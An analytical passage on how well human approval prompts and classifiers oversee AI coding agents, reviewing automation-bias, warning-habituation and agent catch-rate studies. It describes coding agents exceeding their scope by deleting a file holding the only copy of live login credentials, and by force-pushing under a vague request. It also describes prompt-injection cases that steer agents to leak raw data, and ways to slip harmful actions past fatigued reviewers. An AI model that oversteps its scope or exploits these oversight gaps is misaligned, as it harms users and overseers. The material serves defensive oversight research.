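The most obvious drawback is the extra work. The firm in Zhao's example needs an authorization server, a gateway that nothing can bypass, a policy with version numbers, and someone to compare the logs. It also has to limit who can see records of employees' decisions. The approver may have to pick up a phone to grant a permission that used to take one click.

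Exact scopes also produce more requests. If an approval covers only one version of a file, every correction needs a new approval. In the earlier sum, this raises the cost of review, *c*, and approval fatigue may lower the catch rate, *r*. Zhao proposes letting people approve a defined batch, such as five named documents for one recipient. That seems right for documents that belong together. But the larger the batch, the more it resembles the standing permissions that AWS warns about, and the less likely anyone is to have looked at each item.

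Exact approvals also risk false precision. A hash identifies a file exactly, which makes an approval look thorough even if the approver saw only the file's name. Unlike an auditor's opinion, which comes with a stated level of assurance, a hash doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the file. Exact records also favour what is easy to write down. Software can compare the recipient and the attachment with the grant, but it can't determine from such logs whether an email "discloses no identifying information", a rule Zhao gives as an example of this limit. For the email to the press, that question might well matter most.

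Even when an approval states what it covers, the signer may not have chosen the wording. If a program fills in "reviewed" by default, the record will pass any check that only requires the field not to be empty. A company that wants the field to be informative could leave it blank by default and make "read only" as easy to choose as "reviewed". It would then have to accept that some people will choose "read only", and that a pipeline that needs a review will have to wait for one.

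The most serious objection is that a careless decision can still be recorded accurately. Cigna's doctors could have signed every batch of denials with a name, a time and the word "review", and a guarded commit would have carried out each denial exactly as signed. An interface that shows approvers the consequences of an action might improve their decisions, but a better record can't, because it is made after the decision. The record may make matters worse if, as Green's argument suggests, the company uses it to defend a system that it should have fixed.

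Supporters can reply that an exact statement is easier to prove false, as Jeffrey Stephan's foreclosure affidavits were. Someone who adds a Reviewed-by tag without reviewing the patch has likewise made a false statement, whereas clicking "Allow" states almost nothing. But the exact wording of the affidavits didn't stop Stephan from signing them.

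## What automation and warning research shows about people who approve

Jeffrey Stephan had about a minute for each document, too little to check it. But people also approve things they had the time and information to reject. Psychologists have studied why since the 1990s, mostly with cockpit instruments and medical scans. Security researchers have studied a related problem, people clicking away warnings and consent boxes without reading them.

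### Missing a problem and following bad advice

Automation bias, the over-reliance that Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't point it out. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's recommendation even though better information shows it is wrong.

Both errors could happen in the invented migration. An operator who sees no warning about backups and assumes the script makes a backup commits an error of omission. The operator commits an error of commission by approving the deletion because the agent recommends it, while the auditors' emailed request for the old column is open in another window.

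### A flight simulator with a faulty aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in an experiment published in 1999. Eighty student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka writes that each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the plane passed certain points on a map. Over eight trials of about eight minutes each, 100 events required a response.

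The aid announced events and gave the student instructions. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. The students who had the aid knew that it could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right.

The table gives the average number of correct responses. Some entries are worked out from the averages in Skitka's report.

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
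|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid followed nearly two-thirds of the wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all of them.

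Even so, the aid improved the students' overall score. They gained about 11 correct responses on the ordinary events and lost about six on the other 12. If a mistake on one of those 12 events does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary one, the students were better off without the aid. In agent work the difference in harm can be much larger, since an unnecessary delay may waste a few minutes while a wrongly approved deletion may destroy a customer table.

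The students relied heavily on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. It correctly announced 94% of events, but their guesses averaged 81%. A company that asks its reviewers whether they trust an agent may therefore learn little about how often they follow it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka's group tried several remedies. It told some students that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they must. A third group learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half the students in the experiment also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction. Neither the word nor the order to check made a detectable difference. The lesson about errors helped somewhat. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59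 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but it did not reduce errors of omission. An approval prompt that ends with "Please review carefully" is similar to the "Verify" label, so there is little reason to expect it to work better.

A third study suggests that people use contrary evidence sensibly when it is right in front of them. Seventy students read about an airliner whose computer indicated a fault in one engine while its gauges indicated a fault in the other. They also read how often each source was right, then chose which engine to shut down. Across 18 versions of the question, they showed no overall preference for the computer and mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concludes that the students in the simulator had probably failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking and still believing the aid. The comparison isn't perfect,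 because nobody in the third study had to steer a plane while deciding.

### Attention and expertise

The joystick may explain much of this result, since in the simulator it needed constant attention and the gauges needed it only now and then. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on automation bias and on complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system. They argue that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for their attention.

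Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, which suggests that expertise offers limited protection. They conclude that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Their conclusion about training is a little stronger than Skitka's results, in which one kind of training reduced one kind of error. The students who received that training still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

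If attention is the main problem, changing when people review might help more than training them. An engineer who answers an agent's prompts while writing other code is in much the same position as a student with the joystick. Setting aside half an hour to review the day's deletions, with nothing else open, would remove the competing task. None of these studies tested this with agents, so it is only a reasonable guess.

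*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested professionals on their own work, rather than students in a simulator. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Among the next 40, the researchers made 12 wrong on purpose.

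| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the beginners, but they were still wrong more than half the time. Beginners were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that rated the image too high on the scale. A senior engineer's approval may therefore be worth more than a junior engineer's, which is the assumption behind Amazon's disputed sign-off rule, but it is still far from a guarantee.

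The figures exaggerate the harm from the wrong suggestions because the comparison is with correct suggestions, which may have helped. They don't show how the same radiologists would have rated the same images without any suggestions.

The wrong suggestions in that study tested errors of commission and, when they rated an image too low, something close to errors of omission. A separate experiment tested what happens when an AI system overlooks a cancer. In such cases, the share of cancers that the typical reader found fell from 71% to 39%, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Eye tracking showed that radiologists were less likely to look at a cancer the AI had missed and looked at it for less time, which fits the attention account well.

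The advice in all of these experiments was short, such as which button to press or which number to choose. An agent built on a language model can also write a fluent paragraph arguing that its plan is safe. Some of the experiments Green reviewed found that explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, so people may not read a longer approval request more critically.

### Why people stop reading prompts

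Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated signal. It is one cause of approval fatigue, but people also stop reading prompts because they are tired or have decided that reading isn't worth the time. These causes need different remedies. A tired reviewer needs rest and will do worse at other work too. Someone habituated to a prompt can be wide awake, and may start noticing it again if its appearance changes.

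A reasoned decision to skip a check depends on how long the check takes and how much harm it could prevent. Suppose a developer sees 1,000 prompts, one of them harmful, and each takes five seconds to read. Reading them all would take about 83 minutes. Skipping them is reasonable if the damage takes ten minutes to undo, but reckless if it is permanent and affects customers. A new colour or layout shouldn't much change the behaviour of a developer who skips prompts for this reason, but fewer harmless prompts might.

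In *Tuning out security warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured habituation with brain scans, eye tracking and a three-week field experiment on the permission warnings people see when they install apps. Users followed the warnings less and less over the three weeks, but compliance declined much less among those who saw "polymorphic" warnings, whose appearance kept changing. At the end, nearly 80% of that group still behaved safely, compared with 55% of those who saw the same design every time, according to an article of the same name from Temple University's Fox School of Business.

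The gap is good evidence that habituation was part of the problem. If users had only been tired, or had only decided that the warnings were useless, changing the warnings' appearance should have made less difference. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) reports the same pattern in an earlier experiment that used brain scans over a five-day working week.

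Varying the design of agent approval prompts has limits. Three weeks is short compared with years of approving commands every day, and people may eventually get used to the variation too. A changing layout also makes it harder to find the important part of a request. Variation would probably work best on the few prompts that concern deletions or payments, so that they look different from the rest.

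People can also approve a new prompt out of habit if it resembles ones they have seen before. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell tested 12 versions of a consent dialog, which differed in wording and presentation, on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording reduced agreement, although research in social psychology had led them to expect the opposite. Button labels that made clear the choice was voluntary also reduced it. The more a dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily users accepted it. Böhme and Köpsell's explanation is that years of having to accept licence agreements to use programs had taught people to agree without thinking. They used the time people took to answer, and whether they opened the help page, as signs of who was thinking about the choice.

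Agreeing to the dialog wasn't necessarily a mistake, so this experiment doesn't measure a catch rate. It does help explain consent fatigue, the same decline in attention under repeated consent requests. An approval prompt with a block of text above a highlighted "Allow" button looks like many dialogs people have accepted before, so a new user may treat it the same way on the first day. Wording that makes refusal sound normal, such as "Run this deletion" beside an equally prominent "Don't run it", might lead more people to stop and choose.

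The person who adds a prompt rarely suffers the consequences of the attention it uses up. In *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, Böhme and Grossklags compare this to pollution. Human attention is scarce, and each false alarm or unnecessary question leaves less of it for every other system that needs it. In a company with many agents, one team might require approval for a harmless formatting command because that seems cautious. Another team's request to delete a database may then get less attention because the person reviewing it has already clicked "Allow" thirty times.

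### Warnings that people do heed

Laboratory studies had given security warnings a poor reputation before Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied ordinary browsing in *Alice in Warningland*. They recorded more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome, from users who had agreed to share data. Malware warnings concern sites that may infect a computer, and phishing warnings concern sites that try to trick people into giving away information. An SSL warning appears when the browser can't confirm that it has a secure connection to the real site. The table shows how often users continued to the site despite the warning.

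| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six warnings, then, most people turned back. This is hard to square with the idea that people click through everything.

One likely reason is that the malware and phishing warnings were nearly always right, while SSL warnings were often false alarms caused by badly configured websites. Akhawe and Felt point out that ignoring a false alarm can be safe and rational. They also found signs of habituation. Among Chrome's SSL warnings, users clicked through the most common type most often, at a rate of 81.8%, and dismissed it fastest. The rate for expired certificates, a rarer problem, was 57.4%.

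The large gap between the two browsers' SSL warnings is harder to interpret. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on each visit. Suppose someone avoids one faulty site and visits another nine times. That person clicks through one warning out of two in Firefox and nine out of ten in Chrome. Chrome also blocked users from continuing to some important sites, which took warnings that people might have heeded out of the count. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this blocking could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. The Firefox figure also comes from people testing a pre-release version.

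The design of a warning does affect how people respond, however. Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to steer people towards the safe choice, and the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

Several of the smaller findings apply directly to the design of approval prompts:

- **Extra clicks did little.** Chrome users had to click twice to get past a malware or phishing warning and Firefox users only once, yet Chrome users got past them more often. Once people had decided to continue, another button rarely changed their minds. A second "Are you sure?" before a deletion may not help much either.
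- **Hardly anyone opened the details.** Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of SSL warnings, and no Firefox user in the sample opened "Technical Details". If an approval prompt puts the script behind a link, most approvers probably won't read it.
- **Quick answers were mostly a bad sign.** Of the Chrome users who continued past an SSL warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds. It took 3.5 seconds for the same share of those who turned back to do so.
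- **Technical skill may have made people less careful.** Among Firefox users, 34.8% of those on Linux clicked through phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows, although Linux offers no special protection against phishing.

The last finding is a concern for coding agents, because many of the people who approve their actions are experienced developers. It isn't conclusive, because Akhawe and Felt did not measure skill directly and the pattern did not hold for every warning.

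### How far the results apply to agents

The most encouraging evidence comes from warnings that appear rarely and are usually right. Firefox showed a malware warning when there was reason to suspect a site, and the safe response was to turn back. Many agent approval prompts appear often and without such a reason. When an agent asks before every shell command, the correct answer is nearly always "Allow", so the prompt is more like a licence agreement than a malware warning. Prompts that appear only before irreversible actions are closer to malware warnings, but only if a fair share of the requests deserve a refusal.

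The exact error rates from the experiments don't transfer to agent pipelines. The flight aid failed in 12 of 100 events and the mammography suggestions in 12 of 40, while an agent doing routine work might propose something harmful once in a thousand actions. Reviewers would then have fewer occasions to practise refusing and more reason to relax. None of these experiments tested failures that rare, so they can't establish whether reviewers would miss an even larger share.

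Higher stakes, however, could make engineers more careful than laboratory participants. No real plane or patient was at risk in the laboratory, whereas an engineer approving a change to a live database has a good deal to lose. Akhawe and Felt cite a laboratory study of SSL warnings in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through. An engineer working on a live database wouldn't share the feeling of safety that some of them reported, but would certainly share others' wish to finish the task.

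Approvers also get poor feedback. When someone clicks "Allow" without reading, usually nothing goes wrong, so the click seems to have been right. If it was wrong, the damage may appear weeks later, in a part of the system that someone else looks after. The known-bad requests suggested earlier for testing reviewers could also give them feedback, provided they soon learn which ones they missed.

The most important factor is probably whether approvers can check the request without relying on the agent. The students in the simulator had unusually good conditions for checking, with accurate gauges on the same screen, and they still followed most of the wrong instructions. An approver may have to open a long script, find out which programs use a table and test a backup. Skitka's airliner study suggests putting that evidence in the prompt. For the migration, a separate program could compare the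 script with the plan and show "Backup: in the plan, missing from the script" beside the request. If the agent wrote the comparison, it could repeat the mistake that the comparison is meant to expose.

Without such evidence, an approval provides less assurance than it seems to. Suppose one script in 100 is harmful and the agent describes every script as safe. A reviewer approves all the good scripts and refuses 35% of the harmful ones, about as often as the students resisted wrong instructions. The chance that an approved script is harmful then falls from 1% to about 0.65%. If the reviewer refuses 90% of the harmful scripts, it falls to about 0.1%.

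## How often people stop a dangerous agent action

The 35% in that example comes from students in a flight simulator. In 2026, several researchers directly measured how people respond to AI agents, and the largest study found a much lower catch rate.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment and answer approval prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command never ran. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about their approvals.

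Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier, which blocked 937 (89%). The table shows how the two sets of decisions overlap, with some entries calculated from Anthropic's totals.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
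| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers did worst on the commands that the classifier also missed, refusing 6 of 116, or about 5%. Six refusals are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but a company that uses a person as a second check should not assume that the person will catch 13.6% of the commands the classifier misses.

The catch rate also fell during the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue and habituation would both produce such a fall. But part of it could be because testers who reached 50 prompts had clicked through quickly from the start, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. Even early in the session, about 83% of testers approved the command, so growing tired during the study can't explain most of the misses.

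The testers had little reason to care about the outcome, because the code wasn't theirs and they could reasonably assume that a command in a test environment would do no real damage. Engineers working on live systems would probably refuse more often. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and the study can't show which effect was larger.

Anthropic published the result in the announcement of its new default, so it stood to benefit from a wide gap between people and the classifier. It also decided what counted as clearly dangerous, and the announcement doesn't list the commands. If they closely matched the classifier's blocking rules, the 89% catch rate overstates how well it would do on other dangerous commands. That wouldn't explain the testers' misses, since obviously dangerous commands should be easier for people to catch too. Willison accepts that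 constantly asking people to approve actions doesn't work, but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

Anthropic gives no figures for the harmless prompts in the same sessions, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. Readers can't tell how often the testers refused those prompts or how often the classifier would have blocked them.

People also usually fail to notice a problem that lies in an agent's work as a whole rather than in a single command. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people three tasks each with agents the researchers had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé changed how the agent ranked job candidates. Afterwards, participants were asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. The rate of noticing was 8.6% among those who saw a general warning once at the start, 20.0% among those who saw a reminder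 beside every reply, and 25.0% among those whose work was stopped by an alert until they acknowledged it. Technical professionals noticed slightly less often than everyone else under all three warnings.

These rates measure how often people noticed a problem, which doesn't show how often they would have stopped the action. The comparison between the warnings is also shaky, because the paper's methods section describes three groups of about 100 people, but its results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. Even so, the highest of the three rates is low for people who had just clicked through an alert about suspicious output.

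### Rejected actions and rejected plans

Anthropic reports that in ordinary use of Claude Code, people reject 3% of the individual actions they are asked to approve and 39% of the plans. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely, which is plausible. But neither figure measures how often people stop dangerous actions, because both are rejection rates across all requests, whether dangerous or not.

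If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a 3% rejection rate means 30 refusals, and the dangerous request may not be among them.

People also say no for reasons that have nothing to do with danger. A user may reject a plan because it rewrites a module they wanted to keep. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to sort 500,000 human interruptions of Claude Code by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Concern that an action looked dangerous was not among the five most common reasons.

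People probably have similar motives for interrupting an agent and for rejecting its plan, though the two actions are different. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which interviewed and surveyed software practitioners, found that they care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. The 39% therefore supports the argument that people add knowledge the agent lacks, but it is much weaker evidence that they detect danger.

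Rejection rates also depend on which prompts people see. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may equally have improved, or the mix of users and commands may have changed.

Rejection rates don't capture how some experienced users supervise an agent. They watch it work and step in when it goes wrong, but they may never reject an approval prompt because none appear. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

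To measure a catch rate, researchers have to know which requests deserved a refusal, and in practice that means planting some.

### Fewer questions, and the same answers

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) planted seven such requests in a simulated day of 18 actions. The other 11 actions were necessary for the agent's tasks, such as handling email and getting the user to the airport. The 113 participants did not work in software.

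One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They allowed necessary actions 94.1% of the time and denied the seven actions that went beyond the task 59.7% of the time. Each decision took them about eight seconds on average.

This is a far better result than Anthropic's, but the task was easier in some ways. More than a third of the requests deserved a refusal, and each prompt described the action in plain language instead of showing a shell command. Some of the overreach also wasn't dangerous. In this group, 88.2% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested step that few people would mind. Only 20.6% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling, and about a third let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

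Removing routine prompts, as tiered approval does, did not raise the catch rate in this study. For a second group of 44 people, an AI model had already allowed eight of the necessary actions, so the participants decided on only ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. They approved 46.1% of the overreach, slightly more than the group that saw all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anybody, so the result could differ over a full working day.

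The third group wrote its rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They then approved 66.8% of the overreach that the agent asked about. Yan can't say why this group approved more, and the comparison covers only the actions that people had chosen to decide later. This group let the most overreach through, yet all three groups reported feeling firmly in control.

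The case for asking people to review fewer actions is stronger in simulations. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a person who reviews a coding agent's actions and catches every dangerous one up to a fixed number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching one drops by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With that number set at 25 and a test set of 125 deliberately difficult actions, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% of actions.

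In this simulation, more oversight made the system less safe. An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one harmful request behind dozens of dull ones. But no people took part, and the result follows from the fatigue curve Turan assumed. Turan calls it a modelling result and says a human study is needed.

The only roughly comparable measurements don't fit the curve well. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in their sessions, less than Turan's simulated reviewer catches when exhausted. If real reviewers start that low, removing prompts can recover only the dozen or so percentage points they lose during a session. Any larger improvement would require another change, such as to what the prompts show.

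### Showing people the consequence

An approval prompt usually describes the agent's next step, which can look harmless when the danger comes from earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". A note from a vendor contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, and the file name doesn't reveal the raw data. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see that sending it would break the user's rule.

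Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. A separate program records what the agent does and traces which data went into which file, without relying on the agent's own account. The screen follows four principles:

1. It quotes the user's original restriction word for word, so that reviewers don't have to remember it.
2. It shows the exact tool, file and recipient, and the system checks again if any of them changes after the review.
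3. It combines the earlier steps and the pending one into a single statement of the consequence. In the example, the statement is that the attachment contains material from the raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor.
4. It links each part of that statement to the recorded events behind it, and shows missing evidence as missing.

The statement does not tell the reviewer that the action breaks a rule. In the invented migration, a screen like this would quote the plan's promise of a backup, name the script, and show that it deletes the address column even though no earlier step made a backup. The operator would still have to decide what to do.

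To test the design, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's rules, for a total of 960.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
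| Prompt with the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence summary (the ledger) | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals were less than half as common with the ledger as with the ordinary prompt, and most of that drop came from simply giving people the relevant facts. The log and the ledger contain the same facts, so the difference between their results reflects how the facts were organized. After statistical adjustment, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Organizing the facts may therefore have made no difference to unsafe approvals, though each decision took about five seconds less with the ledger than with the log.

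For violations that depended on several linked steps, the log and the ledger did equally badly, with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 each. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files.

Better screens also have drawbacks. Compared with the ordinary prompt, the ledger doubled the time per decision and raised wrongful refusals from 8.3% to 14.2% of legitimate requests. Suppose a team handles 1,000 requests and one is dangerous. At the same rates, the ledger would raise the chance of stopping the dangerous one from 45% to about 76%, but the team would spend nearly five more hours reviewing and refuse about 59 more legitimate requests. That could be worthwhile for database deletions but would make no sense for formatting commands.

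Half of the requests in the study were malicious. Reviewers who rarely see a malicious request would probably refuse a smaller share of both malicious and harmless ones.

The volunteers also saw only correct summaries. In a separate test without people, the program behind the ledger recognized 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported too little evidence in six. A reviewer who has learned to trust the summary may approve a request because the summary doesn't mention a problem. This would be an error of omission like the ones in the flight simulator. Hossain and colleagues want a study with deliberately wrong summaries to measure how often it happens.

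The same program could also block actions without asking anyone. In trials with two agents, harmful effects occurred in 110 of 240 malicious runs without the block and in 13 with it. Completed legitimate tasks fell from 214 to 206 out of 240. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases in which the program lacks evidence, because human judgment adds most there.

### What "approved" is worth as evidence

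Someone who finds "approved" in a log usually wants to know how likely it is that the action was dangerous. The catch rate alone doesn't answer that, because a reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect one. The reader needs to compare how often the reviewer approves dangerous actions with how often the same reviewer approves harmless ones:

*k* = (approval rate for dangerous actions) ÷ (approval rate for harmless actions)

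*k* is the rate at which a reviewer approves dangerous actions divided by the rate at which they approve safe ones. The odds that an approved action is dangerous are the odds before the review multiplied by *k*. If *k* is 1, the reviewer approves dangerous and safe actions equally often, so an approval is not evidence that the action is safe. The closer *k* is to 0, the stronger the evidence from an approval.

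If reviewers saw a million requests, 1,000 of them dangerous, with the ordinary prompt from the ledger study, they would approve 550 of the dangerous requests and about 916,000 of the harmless ones. The dangerous share would fall from 1 in 1,000 requests before review to about 0.60 in 1,000 approved requests. The table shows the same calculation for the other results.

| Review | Dangerous actions approved | Harmless actions approved | *k* | Dangerous actions per 1,000 approved, if 1 in 1,000 was dangerous beforehand |
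|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, testers with ordinary prompts | 86.4% | 97% (stand-in) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Yan, every action reviewed | 40.3% (overreach) | 94.1% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The testers' approval rate for harmless prompts is missing, so the top row uses 97%, the overall approval rate among real Claude Code users. If the testers approved 99% of harmless prompts, *k* would be 0.87, and if they approved 90% it would be 0.96. If they refused harmless prompts as often as dangerous ones, a reader could not use their approvals to judge whether a prompt was dangerous.

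The rows from different studies aren't directly comparable either. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long session, Yan's participants saw some overreach that was merely presumptuous, and the ledger volunteers knew they were there to judge requests. Only the three rows from the ledger study compare interfaces under the same conditions, so the table can't show that Yan's screen is better than Claude Code's.

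The starting rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and it affects the results more than the choice of interface does. In the OpenAI sample that Trębacz and colleagues described, the automated reviewer refused about 1 request in 100, although a refused request isn't necessarily dangerous. Starting from 1 in 100, the same reviews would leave about 8.9 dangerous actions per 1,000 approved with Anthropic's testers, 6.0 with the ordinary prompt and 2.8 with the consequence summary. Approved actions are mostly safe because agents mostly propose safe actions, and the approval adds only a little safety.

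An endorsement of safety would need much stronger evidence. For review to make a dangerous action a hundred times less likely, reviewers could approve only about one dangerous request in 100 (*k* ≈ 0.01), and no interface in the table comes near that rate.

An approval is also weaker evidence when someone gives it late in a session. Anthropic's testers approved about 95% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, which gives a *k* of about 0.98. An approval at that point is almost no evidence that a command is safe.

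Relying on multiple approvals is also risky. Two reviews with a *k* of 0.60 each would have a combined *k* of 0.36, but only if the second reviewer's mistakes were unrelated to the first's. They were related in Anthropic's study, where testers approved 110 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed. A human approval after the classifier's therefore has a *k* of about 0.98 and adds almost no protection.

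The same calculation works for automated checks. The classifier allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study and, in March, 99.6% of ordinary actions, which together suggest a *k* of about 0.11. But in the stress test by Ji and colleagues, where permitted and forbidden items appeared side by side, it allowed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions it reviewed and 68.1% of the legitimate ones. That gives the version tested in April a *k* of about 1. The classifier's approval can therefore be good evidence in one kind of work and useless in another.

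A company that plants known-bad requests in its approval queue to see how many its reviewers catch also needs to count how many harmless requests the same reviewers refuse. It needs to measure both on the kind of work it wants the approvals to cover.

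## How later agents and reviewers stretch an earlier approval

Even a careful reviewer's approval covers only what that reviewer examined. Later in an agent pipeline, a classifier, a subagent or another person may treat that approval as permission for something else.

### When a classifier looks for consent

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode allows some risky actions if the user has authorized them, so it has to decide what counts as authorization. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger, then found what Anthropic calls "approval-shaped evidence", something in the session that looked like consent. It did not check whether that consent covered the damage the action could do.

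In one of Anthropic's examples, a user tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent tries to force-push. A force-push overwrites a branch's history on the shared server with the agent's version, which can erase colleagues' work. The user may have wanted tidier code, a clearer description or a shorter list of changes. Only the last of these might need a force-push, and the user never mentioned one.

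When a user has approved a similar action earlier in the session, Anthropic's answer is that "one approval isn't a pattern". A user might let an agent delete an old branch after checking that its contents are already in the main code. That check doesn't cover the next old branch, which may contain a colleague's only copy of unfinished work.

The classifier is already instructed to avoid such mistakes. It should treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good. Reading users' words much more strictly would probably block a lot of work they want done, because people rarely name the exact command they have in mind. The evidence is thin, however, since the classifier missed only about nine of the 52 real cases.

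Agents stretch vague requests in the same way when no classifier is checking them. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents ordinary tasks with no hostile instructions. One task was to tidy a folder of five files, two of which were trash. Three of the four agents deleted a file that held the only copy of the login details for a live system.

Qu and colleagues also gave Claude Code pairs of prompts that were identical except for a paragraph stating what the user consented to. Claude Code went beyond the permitted scope in 17.1% of runs without the paragraph and in none with it. This supports the case for exact approvals, at least when one agent receives the user's words directly. Qu and colleagues instead conclude that tests with the scope spelled out make agents look safer than they are, because real users seldom spell it out.

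### How a subagent's task comes to look authorized

When an agent delegates work, its instruction appears in the subagent's session where the user's message would normally be. Suppose a user asks why a report is slow. The agent decides that an old database column is to blame and tells a subagent to delete it. The user only asked a question, but a classifier given only the subagent's session would treat the agent's instruction as a direct order from the user.

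Auto mode therefore checks the task before the subagent starts. The classifier still has the user's own messages then, so it can distinguish the user's requests from the agent's additions and refuse the handoff. Auto mode also reviews the subagent's actions after it finishes, in case hostile text redirected it along the way, but this check only attaches a warning to the results.

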